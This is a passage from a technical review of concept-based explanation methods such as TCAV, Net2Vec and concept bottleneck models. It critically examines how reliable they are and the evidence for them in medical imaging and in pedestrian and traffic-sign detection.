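| ResNet-50, skin lesions, difference of means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet-121, faces, difference of means | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, difference of means | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, SVM | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

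If an earlier layer gave every concept an uninformative score of 0.5, its agreement with the penultimate layer would be at least 0.5. Values such as 0.20 and 0.24 therefore come from layers whose scores mostly conflict with those of the penultimate layer. Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of means may give worse directions on a problem as complex as ImageNet, and they recommend the SVM there. Their ImageNet test used only one concept, stripes, so the exception could also be specific to stripes.

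A user can't tell which row of the table a new network will resemble without computing the scores for the earlier layers, which the shortcut is meant to avoid. The time saved is also modest, at 13% to 32% in their measurements on face images. For an audit, computing several layers seems worth the extra time. The shortcut makes more sense when TCAV runs thousands of times, for example inside a training procedure, on a network where somebody has already checked that the layers' scores agree.

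### Variation between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Using more random images often doesn't make the score more stable, a problem that Schnoor and colleagues address with soft votes. Averaging the scores from separate runs does help, because it divides the variance by the number of runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1 for four runs and 0.02 for 100.

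Some users need the CAV more than the score, for instance to remove a concept from a network's activations. Wenkmann and Garreau advise them to put all their random images into one run and use the difference of means, which gave the most stable direction for the same computing time in tests on tabular data. The number of images needed depends on the layer and the classifier's settings, so what was enough for one network may not be enough for another.

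The type of classifier can matter more than the number of images. Aslam and colleagues compared the SVM with the difference of means in 13 combinations of network and dataset, and the difference of means had the lower standard deviation in 11. For a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions, the standard deviation was 0.27 with the SVM and 0.11 with the difference of means. They also tested a network that separates blond from other hair in photographs of celebrities. More than 99% of the blond people in the dataset wear no necktie, so the network may have learned to treat a tie as evidence against blond hair. In one layer of a DenseNet-121, the SVM gave "necktie" an average score of 0.52 for the non-blond class, with a standard deviation of 0.40, while the difference of means gave a score of exactly 1 in all 30 runs.

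A score can be the same in every run and still be wrong, because every run uses the same concept images, and those images may share features other than the concept.

### Mixed concepts and fixed positions

*Explaining Explainability* calls a CAV entangled when it represents other concepts besides its own, and uses three versions of Elements to produce entanglement deliberately. In the first, every combination of colour and shape is equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles can be red, and the two CAVs became slightly similar. In the third, all triangles are red and nothing else is, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point in opposing directions, so a CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

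Entanglement also affects TCAV scores. With the second version, "red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles", which is not defined by colour. The network made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so the researchers conclude that it probably did not use redness and that the score is misleading. But the accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need redness. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so the network could still have learned to use redness, and a TCAV score can't show whether it did.

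CAVs can also depend on where a concept appears. In a convolutional layer, an analyst can arrange a CAV's numbers back into the layer's grid and measure the length of the vector at each position, which the paper calls the spatial norm. When the probe images had stripes only on the left, the norms were large on the left and close to zero on the right, so the right half of the image had almost no effect on the TCAV score. This dependence on position can be useful if it is deliberate. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often did not differ from random CAVs, which correctly showed that this network's output depends on position.

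### A melanoma classifier

The same paper applies these ideas to a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained to recognise melanoma. They took medical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, from an expert-labelled dataset, using 70 images per concept and 30 sets of negative images. They also labelled three features that should not affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

The classifiers for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negatives were random skin images, and 60% to 75% accurate when the negatives were images in which the experts had marked the concept as absent. The TCAV scores looked convincing with both kinds of negatives. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

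However, with the "absent" images as negatives, the CAVs for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a positive similarity only with the CAV for irregular blood vessels. The researchers suspect this happened because both CAVs used the same negatives, so each partly meant "unlike those images". They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support meaningful TCAV scores.

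The classifiers for corners, borders and rulers were 80% to 90% accurate, but their results were not much clearer. The CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image, which suggested a bias in the probe images. Randomly flipping some of those images raised the accuracy for all three features but hardly changed where the CAV for dark borders responded. After this change, "ruler" counted towards melanoma in one layer and against it in another, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

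### Checks a user can run

All these failures can happen by accident, and people can also manipulate CAVs deliberately. Most of them leave the TCAV score looking normal, so users have to check for them separately.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Measure the CAV's accuracy on new images from the same collection | The classifier has memorised its examples, or the layer does not represent the concept |
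| Measure its accuracy on a second collection | The CAV depends on backgrounds or other features of one collection |
| Retrain the final layer on the probe images and count how many original predictions it reproduces | The probe images are too unlike the training data |
| Compare how easy the concept and the class are to learn | The explanation relies on a concept that the network can barely detect |
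| Repeat the run with new images and compare the scores with those of random CAVs | The result is sampling noise |
| Compute the CAV with both an SVM and a difference of means | The result depends on the classifier |
| Test several layers | The result holds in one layer only |
| Compare the CAVs of related and opposite concepts | The CAV mixes concepts, or reflects its negative images |
| Map the CAV's spatial norms | The CAV represents the concept in only one part of the image |

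If there are enough concept images, each repeated run should use a new set of them as well as a new set of random images. The significance test of Kim and colleagues redraws only the random images. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that redraws both in each of 20 runs.

Accuracy and the similarity between CAVs are sensible first checks because neither requires gradients or TCAV scores. In the melanoma example, these two checks were enough to rule out the medical CAVs, while the agreement between layers would have encouraged a user to trust them.

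## Experience in medicine

Medicine suits concept-based methods because doctors already use named signs to describe what they see. Dermatologists examining a magnified mole can use a seven-point checklist that includes irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. Radiologists have a comparable list for liver lesions, LI-RADS, and *From black-box prediction to transparent insight* suggests building the LI-RADS signs into concept bottleneck models. Doctors also know which diagnosis each sign should support, so they can compare an explanation with the answer they expect.

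Labelled images already exist for some of these lists. One skin-lesion dataset records the checklist signs, and eight of them each have between 96 images (regular streaks) and 392 (irregular dots and globules). Such labels take experts a long time to produce, and *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* lists the need for detailed annotation among the main obstacles to bottleneck models. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (2025) instead trains a network on 23 million combinations of an image, a text and concepts from a standard medical vocabulary.

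Concept methods are still a small part of medical AI. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered used any explanation method. Most of those used heatmaps, and concept-based explanations were largely unexplored.

### Retinas and tumour tissue

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Their concepts were signs that doctors use, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. According to the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, TCAV identified the correct signs as important for some grades, and the mismatches could help find and fix the network's errors. This interpretation assumes that TCAV described the network correctly. If laser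 scars appear mostly in eyes with advanced disease, a CAV for scars may partly represent advanced disease in general, and a surprising score could be due to the CAV rather than the network.

Graziani and colleagues built regression concept vectors for tumour tissue from measured properties of cell nuclei. The vectors for one of these properties were too unstable to interpret.

In *Concept-Driven Explainability Methods for AI in Medical Diagnostics*, Šimko designed a prototype interface for breast-cancer grading. It lets a pathologist propose a concept, which the developers then test with TCAV. One pathologist rated 12 kinds of explanation for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The two concept-based kinds scored 8, two others scored 5, and the remaining eight scored 1. These ratings record one person's preferences and don't show whether the explanations were correct or would have improved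 her grading.

### One set of skin signs on three datasets

Photographs of skin lesions from different hospitals differ in contrast and brightness, and classifiers often lose accuracy on a new collection. Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, tested whether TCAV results change as well. They used three collections of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles):

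| Collection | Nevi | Melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| BCN20000 | 2,721 | 1,918 |
| HAM10000 | 4,234 | 465 |
| MSK | 1,282 | 565 |

They trained 16 network designs on each of the three collections, 48 networks in total. Their concepts were the eight signs in the labelled checklist dataset. Three suggest a harmless mole: a typical pigment network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules. Five suggest melanoma: the irregular versions of those three, a blue-whitish veil, and regression structures, such as shiny white areas. For each sign and network, they trained 20 linear classifiers on different splits of the checklist data. They then computed TCAV scores for every network on photographs from all three collections.

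To summarise thousands of scores, they defined a concept detection score. They kept a sign's TCAV score if the sign should count towards a class, and used 1 minus the score if it should count against the class. For example, irregular streaks should count towards melanoma and against nevus, so TCAV scores of 0.9 for melanoma and 0.2 for nevus would become 0.9 and 0.8. They then averaged over the 20 runs and over all the harmless signs or all the melanoma signs. A result of 1 means that every sign in the group affects the network as it should according to the checklist.

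The classifiers recognised the signs moderately well on unseen checklist images, with an average F1 score of 0.705, compared with about 0.5 for classifiers trained on random labels. About 78% of the TCAV results differed significantly from the random baseline. Changing the collection of photographs moved the median concept detection score by only 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. Individual networks varied more, with gaps between collections of up to 0.238. The three largest gaps came from networks trained on HAM10000, which has the fewest melanomas.

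The comparison between collections uses only the two group averages, so it does not show which individual signs transferred. If one sign's score rose by 0.3 on a new collection and another's in the same group fell by 0.3, the group's score would not change. Neither group did clearly worse. The average gap per network, across the conditions in the paper's table, works out at 0.029 for the harmless signs and 0.033 for the melanoma signs. The training data seemed to matter more than the test photographs, since networks trained on MSK had the lowest scores throughout, especially for the harmless signs.

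Schwinghammer and colleagues contrast these stable scores with the classifiers' predictions, which generalise poorly, but they did not measure how much accuracy their 48 networks lost on the other collections. The evidence for that loss comes from an earlier study by Fogelberg and colleagues (2023). It is therefore unknown whether networks with stable concept scores also keep more of their accuracy, and Schwinghammer and colleagues leave this question to future research.

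The study's design also makes stable scores likely. Each CAV came from the checklist dataset and stayed the same when the photographs changed, so only the gradients could alter a TCAV score. The researchers took activations just after the last convolutional layer, close to the output. If only a weighted sum followed that layer, the scores could not change. They did change slightly, so at least some of the networks had more than a weighted sum after that layer, but a few final layers may still behave almost like one.

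The three collections have no concept labels either, so the researchers could not check whether a CAV for streaks still detected streaks in them. The study supports only the conclusion that a fixed network and a fixed CAV usually give similar TCAV scores on photographs from another hospital. A hospital that defined the concepts with its own images would get new CAVs, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that changing the probe dataset can change most of an explanation.

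### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas. In the first phase, they saw each image with the AI's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same images and diagnoses with an explanation that named a characteristic sign and marked where it appeared.

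Average balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for melanomas and nevi, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = 0.013). Each dermatologist classified 16 images, so the gain is less than half an additional correct classification per dermatologist. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the phase with explanations always came second, some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, citing radiology research that found doctors have limited memory for images they have seen. An earlier study by the same group found an improvement that was not statistically significant.

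Even if the explanations caused the gain, the gain would not show that they were faithful. The classifier predicts the diagnosis and the signs through separate outputs, so the diagnosis does not depend on the predicted signs, unlike in a strict bottleneck model. An explanation could help a dermatologist by pointing out a real sign that the classifier did not use for its diagnosis.

Other results suggest that explanations may add little benefit beyond the prediction itself. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations based on learned prototypes reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not significant (*p* = 0.6). With only ten clinicians, the study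 could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### From recorded scans to a clinic

Among these studies, the most extensive clinical testing of a concept bottleneck model was in fetal ultrasound. To estimate a fetus's weight, a clinician must capture standard views of the head, abdomen and thigh bone. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, built a model that assesses whether an image is good enough. It outlines the anatomy, grades properties such as symmetry and magnification, and then classifies the image from those properties.

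They developed the model with 9,352 images from 17 Danish hospitals, and its classification accuracy was 96.3%. They then tested it on 100 newly recorded scans from two hospitals:

- Thirty-six experts compared the image that the model picked from each recording with the one the clinician had picked. On average, 22.8% of the ratings favoured the model's image, 24.5% favoured the clinician's, and 52.6% found them equal.
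- Two experts checked the explanations for 120 images. They agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the graded properties in 74.2%.
- Clinicians from six hospitals rated the outlines as useful in 72.4% of cases and the graded properties in 75.0%.

Experts disagreed with about a quarter of the property grades even though classification accuracy was high. This result matters most for the explanations. The usefulness ratings came from a few selected images per standard view, so they do not show whether the feedback would help someone performing an ultrasound scan.

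Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, tried a model of the same type during live scans at a Copenhagen hospital. Six medical students scanned two pregnant volunteers. Two students saw the full explanations, two saw only how close they were to a standard view, and two had no help. One of the students with full explanations found them useful and the other was neutral. The four students who had help moved the probe around blindly until the model recognised a view, and several wanted the model to show which way to move it. The model took about 1.2 seconds per video frame on the computer that met the hospital's safety requirements, and the students asked for a higher frame rate.

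An obstetrician who tried the system used it differently, taking screenshots during the scan and afterwards using the explanations to choose the best ones for the report. The trial was too small to measure benefit, but it showed practical problems that a test on recordings would not reveal. Wong and colleagues point to a similar experience with a retinopathy detector that had over 90% sensitivity and specificity in the laboratory. In clinics, it rejected 21% of images as too poor to grade, although human readers found them acceptable.

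### How much of the evidence involves clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven studies used heatmaps or similar methods, and only six used concepts. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk.

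Of the 51 studies, 36 assessed the effect on clinical decisions or diagnostic accuracy, 34 of them with a dedicated measurement. Only four studies tested explanations prospectively in real or nearly real clinical work. One of those four, by Bashir and colleagues, was concept-based, and its model analysed recorded scans. The review gives no total for studies with data from more than one hospital.

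Ud Din and colleagues consider concept-based methods promising. Their most direct comparison comes from two studies of prostate scans. In one, seven radiologists who used interactive concept explanations reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately. In the other, ten radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly. The studies differed in design and participants, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference. In another study they review, six clinicians saw scores for visual attributes together with prototypes, and their confidence rose for wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

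The studies described above differ widely in the evidence they provide:

| Study | Data | Clinicians | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinghammer and colleagues | Three skin-lesion collections from different hospitals | None | Not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues | Two collections, one from several clinics | 76 | Accuracy up 2.8 points |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Fetal ultrasound images | 10 | No significant change from explanations |
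| Bashir and colleagues | 17 hospitals for development, two for testing | Experts and trainees from several hospitals | Not tested |
| Wong and colleagues | Live scans in one hospital | Two, plus six students | Interviews only |
| Šimko | Prototype interface | One | Not tested |

At least three of these six studies used data from more than one hospital, and two measured how explanations changed clinicians' answers. None documents a concept-based tool in routine clinical use.

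All this evidence comes from images. Ud Din and colleagues excluded electronic health records, where they expect explanations to take other forms, such as ranked tables or written reasons. A concept in a patient's record might be "worsening kidney function", which an analyst would have to define from a series of test results and dates. The results for skin photographs and ultrasound provide little evidence on whether a CAV for such a concept would be reliable.

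### Agreement with medical knowledge

Researchers often treat an explanation as validated when it matches the signs a doctor would name. A study of endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera, shows how this can fail. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a public image collection to tell normal images from abnormal ones. They used TCAV to test two concepts, polyps and medical instruments. The polyp concept scored 1 for "abnormal" and 0 for "normal", while the instrument concept had no significant effect on either class. The TCAV scores seemed to match the expectations of the five gastroenterologists who reviewed the explanations.

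However, the network did respond to instruments. When the researchers pasted insertion tubes into images without instruments, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. The network had apparently learned to associate instruments with a healthy gut. This association may not account for the whole drop, because a pasted tube can look unnatural or cover part of a lesion. But a second explanation method, which traces a prediction back through individual channels of the network, had also linked instruments to "normal".

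The choice of layer may help explain why TCAV missed this. The researchers used the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152, which is normally followed only by an averaging step and a weighted sum. Each CAV could therefore give a score of only 0 or 1, whatever the images showed. Polyps scored 1 for "abnormal" with all 20 sets of concept images. Instruments probably scored 0 with some sets and 1 with others, which would make their result non-significant but is not evidence that the network ignored them.

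The agreement was weak evidence because a network can respond to both polyps and instruments. An explanation that agrees with doctors counts in a method's favour only if the method would have been less likely to produce it for a network that worked differently. Suppose TCAV identifies polyps as important for 95% of networks that rely on them, and for 90% of networks that rely instead on something that usually accompanies polyps. An analyst who began with even odds should, after that result, be only about 51% confident that the network relies on polyps.

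The analyst's list of concepts can also make agreement almost automatic. Schwinghammer and colleagues tested eight signs from a medical checklist, so they could not have found that a network relied on a ruler or a dark corner. Their concept detection score also treats agreement with the checklist as perfect detection, so if a network correctly diagnosed melanoma without using streaks, an accurate TCAV score for streaks would lower the result. In the melanoma example from *Explaining Explainability*, irregular features counted towards melanoma as expected, although the researchers had concluded that the CAVs were too poor for meaningful scores.

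*Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* warns that an explanation can look clinically sensible without reflecting how a model decides. In *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment*, a model's concept scores matched established signs of one type of polyp, such as a mucus cap and indistinct borders, but the researchers call these results illustrative and not a clinical validation.

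When an explanation disagrees with doctors, the explanation may be wrong, the network may have learned a shortcut, or the network may have found a real sign that doctors do not use. Storås and colleagues note that a network need not interpret images as doctors do, so an unexpected explanation could reduce a doctor's trust in a correct prediction. Chanda and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which a network and pathologists focused on different parts of tissue slides. The network could have detected something subtle that the pathologists missed, or it could have relied on features that people cannot readily interpret.

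None of the studies described here confirmed that an unfamiliar concept is a medical sign. To do that, researchers would first have to show that changing the concept in an image changes the model's prediction, then test whether the concept predicts a biopsy result or another independent diagnosis in patients from other hospitals. Success in a single hospital would not be enough, because a ruler in the image would also predict melanoma wherever dermatologists measure mainly suspicious moles.

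## Experience in object detection for cars and trains

Most of the medical networks gave one diagnosis per image. To avoid pedestrians, a car needs an object detector, which returns a list of boxes for each image, with a class such as "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1 for every box. TCAV does not fit this task well, because it measures a concept's effect on a single class score, and a detector may report twenty people in one photograph and none in the next. Objects can also be small, so a distant pedestrian's hand may cover only one position in a layer's grid. The analyst has to know where a concept is, since an arm on the left of an image is not evidence of a person on the right.

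The errors that matter most in driving are often missed objects. Zimmermann (2026) warns in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that detectors can miss pedestrians without any sign of failure. A missed pedestrian has no bounding box and therefore no score to explain, so the analyst has to look for evidence inside the network.

### Net2Vec: one linear model for every position

Network Dissection names single grids in a layer's output, usually called filters. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, point out that a layer has far fewer filters than a network needs concepts, so at least some concepts must be combinations of filters. Their method learns one weight per filter for each concept. At each position in the grid, it replaces a filter's value with *b* = 1 if the value is among that filter's highest 0.5% on the probe images, and with *b* = 0 otherwise. It then computes:

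concept score = σ(*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*b*ₖ)

Here *k* is the number of filters, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Positions that score above 0.5 form a mask showing where the concept is. The weights are the same at every position, so the concept vector cannot favour one side of the image, whereas a CAV for a whole flattened layer can.

Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights on Broden images in which people had outlined the concepts. They measured success by set IoU, the ratio of shared area to total area that Network Dissection also uses. On average, combinations of filters did better than the best single filter, by up to four times for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, the masks were best with 8 filters for parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

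Set IoU penalizes the same error more on small objects. If a hand covers a 2 × 2 block of positions and the predicted mask is one column off, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. The same error on a 10 × 10 block gives 90/110, or 0.82.

### Body parts inside a detector

Net2Vec's average set IoU for parts of objects was below 0.05, which a model could reach by marking every pixel. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, adapted the method to detectors while working at Continental, a car-parts supplier. Finding the highest 0.5% of values requires holding the activations for the whole dataset in memory, so Schwalbe dropped that step, with no effect on the results. Schwalbe also changed the training settings and used a loss that directly rewards overlap:

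Dice loss = 1 − 2 × (sum of true × predicted values) / (sum of true values + sum of predicted values)

Schwalbe tested how well two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and the detector Mask R-CNN represented the concepts of legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes. The labels were based on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people's joints are marked. Schwalbe drew lines between the joints to label limbs and used dots for the smaller parts. Mask R-CNN represented the body parts best, while the two classifiers did poorly on hands and feet.

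Schwalbe then checked whether the networks represent near and distant people differently. In the best layers, vectors trained on people of one apparent size had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector trained on all sizes, and the vectors for distant people differed most. Schwalbe concluded that the representation is mostly independent of size, and attributed the lower scores for smaller people to the harshness of the set IoU metric. That may be right, but a real weakness on distant pedestrians would also lower those scores.

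### Checking that limbs belong to a person

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, used such concept models to test the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person". They applied it to Mask R-CNN and a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, on MS COCO photographs. The set IoU of their concept models, with a tuned threshold, was modest:

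| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Leg | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The check leaves the detector unchanged. In one of the versions they compared, it works as follows:

1. Give each pixel inside a "person" box the confidence of that box. Call this value *q*.
2. Read a score for each body part from the detector's activations at the same pixel.
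3. Combine the body-part scores two at a time with a graded form of "or", *a* + *b* − *ab*. Call the result *p*.
4. Compute the violation, *p* × (1 − *q*), which is high when the activations indicate a body part but the detector reports no person.
5. Average the violation over every square of 33 × 33 pixels, about the height of a head, and raise an alarm if the highest average passes a threshold.

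If the scores at one pixel are 0.7 for "arm", 0.2 for "leg" and zero for the rest, then *p* is 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.14 = 0.76. If the detector's confidence in a person there is 0.1, the violation is 0.76 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.68. With a confidence of 0.9, the violation would be 0.08.

Schwalbe and colleagues counted an image as faulty if missed parts of labelled people filled at least half of any such square. They conclude that this one rule uncovers a substantial share of detection errors, which seems overstated for whole images. A faulty image had about a 0.63 chance of getting a higher violation score than a sound one for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet D1, where guessing gives 0.5. The best F1 score for Mask R-CNN was 0.47, while an alarm on every image would score 0.43, given that 27.7% of images were faulty. For EfficientDet D1 the best F1 was 0.76, but the published scores suggest that nearly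 60% of its images were faulty, in which case an alarm on every image would score about 0.74.

The check did better with a strict threshold. For EfficientDet D1, at least 95% of alarms could then be correct, but the check would catch only about a tenth of the faulty images. It was also better at locating errors within images, where the corresponding chance for individual pixels was about 0.83 to 0.85. When Schwalbe and colleagues inspected the worst violations by hand, they found that EfficientDet D1 missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. A developer can use this finding to decide which training images to add.

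A monitor can catch missed people without using named concepts. Zimmermann's monitor compares a detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision network and rejects images where the two diverge. On MS COCO, this raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The two studies define errors differently, so their figures do not show which monitor is better. The limb rule's advantage is that it gives a location and a reason that a developer can check, such as a leg without a person.

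### What a violation means

A violation shows that a linear model can predict a body part from the detector's activations where the detector reports no person. Either the linear model or the detector could be wrong. Mask R-CNN appeared to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets, so an "arm" might belong to a puppet that the detector correctly ignored. A violation also does not show that the detector normally uses limbs to find people, because a linear model can extract information that the detector does not use.

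The absence of a violation is even weaker evidence. If the activations contain no trace of a pedestrian's limbs, *p* is close to zero and the rule holds, even though the detector has missed the person completely. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that rules about typical anatomy can lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, a rule that expects two legs would work less well for pedestrians with one leg.

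Even a confirmed miss may not be dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle, using a tracker that retains objects between video frames. The tracker loses the stopped vehicle only after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. The limb rule's tests used single photographs, so they don't show how long a violation would last on the road.

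### Concepts that depend on the background

The concept models can themselves fail in unfamiliar scenes. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Net2Vec-style models still found objects that had been cut out of public photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. The results were averaged over seven networks, including the detectors YOLOv5s and DETR.

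For the concept "train", the overlap score was 16.6% higher than average on open land, 4.9% lower on roads and 32.5% lower among machinery. On roads, the score was also 6.8% lower for "car" and 2.3% lower for "person". Schwalbe and colleagues are particularly concerned about animals on roads, but the measured effect there was small (0.9% for "red fox"), and the score for "sheep" rose slightly. The evidence that backgrounds matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for that particular danger. Some of the losses may also be due to pasted scenes looking unnatural.

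Training the concept models on varied backgrounds made them more robust, and one round of background replacement was enough for useful results. If a concept still scores badly on some background after this training, the weakness may lie in the network itself.

### Traffic signs in a safety argument

Traffic signs are easier to describe with concepts, because their designers chose the colours, shapes and symbols. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) built a concept bottleneck model for a system that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign. They made the model part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, which splits a safety goal into smaller goals in a tree diagram and links these to evidence.

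Without concepts, the requirement "roadwork signs shall be detected" is translated into a minimum recall and precision for the class. With the bottleneck model, it also includes a minimum recall for each of four concepts: white background, red border, triangular shape and construction-site symbol. Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose rules for use on the road, such as exactly one shape and at most one border colour per sign. They don't specify the minimum values, so the result is closer to a template than a finished argument.

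They tested the model on GTSRB, a public set of German traffic-sign images, using 43 concepts for 43 classes. Over 50 training runs, its average accuracy was 97.34%, against 99.06% for an ordinary network. For one model, they compared concepts with labels:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues treat the zero as evidence that the model is coherent, but it is weak evidence because they gave all signs in a class the same concept labels. A correct list of concepts therefore works as a code for the class, and the second stage only has to learn 43 codes. The table cannot show whether the unit for "red border" responds to the border.

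The best bottleneck model misclassified one roadwork sign as "yield" because it failed to detect the construction-site symbol. The concepts make this error easy to diagnose, but the proposed safeguards would not have caught it, because the remaining concepts, a white triangle with a red border, break none of the rules. Costa de Araujo and colleagues also suggest measuring the severity of an error by the number of wrong concepts. This measure would rank the safety-critical miss among the mildest errors, since the roadwork sign had one wrong concept, while a badly degraded image of an ice warning had seven.

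Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, found the same weakness by comparing the concept lists of different signs. "Yield" differed from most triangular warning signs by a single concept, so the team split "triangular" into "pointing up" and "pointing down", which raised the difference to three. Artificial errors in the concepts then reduced accuracy on "yield" less in tests. The change would not fully solve the problem of the missed roadwork sign, because an upward triangle without a symbol is equally close to most warning signs. But it would allow a rule that every upward triangle must have a symbol, which would flag the error.

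Heidemann and colleagues trained a separate network for each concept, so a developer can improve one without changing the others. They retrained four of the 44 networks with extra images from African, Arabic and Belgian sign collections, and overall accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, or about 21 more signs out of 12,630. They tested only on the German images, so the result does not show that the concepts work on other countries' signs.

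Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect pedestrians to be much harder because their features are subtle and difficult to define. The low scores for wrists and ankles support this expectation.

### How close the tests came to a vehicle

None of these concept-based studies reports a test in a moving vehicle or in a driving simulator.

| Study | Material | Level of trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | Broden | Public images |
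| Schwalbe, body parts | Broden and MS COCO | Public images |
| Schwalbe and colleagues, limb rule | MS COCO | Public images |
| Schwalbe and colleagues, backgrounds | Pascal VOC and part of ImageNet | Public images with new backgrounds |
| Costa de Araujo and colleagues | GTSRB | Public images |
| Heidemann and colleagues | GTSRB and three other sign collections | Public images |

Schwalbe's thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), adds an artificial dataset and describes two real-image datasets as related to driving, but its summary mentions no trial in a vehicle.

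AITHENA, a European project on explainable AI for automated driving, explained its detectors with saliency maps rather than concepts. *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic et al., 2025) describes two methods for producing these maps. One hides random parts of the input and records how the detections change, while the other uses the attention values inside a network that combines camera and laser scanner data. The project tested both methods on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and built an online demonstrator in which users can draw objects into a scene or mask parts of it.

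Researchers could also use recorded drives to compare explanations across cities, cameras and weather conditions. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not examined whether measures of detector explanations are stable across driving datasets. This gap is in research on saliency maps, but the concept studies above do not examine such stability for pedestrians either.

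There is less evidence for railways. Apart from experiments on how people use explanations, it comes from the background study, which includes concepts such as "train" and "streetcar" as objects in public photographs. A train's onboard detector uses images taken from the cab along the track, so testing it would require probe images of people, signals and obstacles from that viewpoint.

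## Experience with language models, sound, time series and games

TCAV needs only activations and a class score, so it also works on networks that process text. The analyst collects sentences that express the concept, instead of images such as pictures of stripes. The network splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer outputs one list of numbers per token. A classifier such as RoBERTa also places a marker at the start of the text and uses the marker's list as a summary, so each text gives one activation of the same length.

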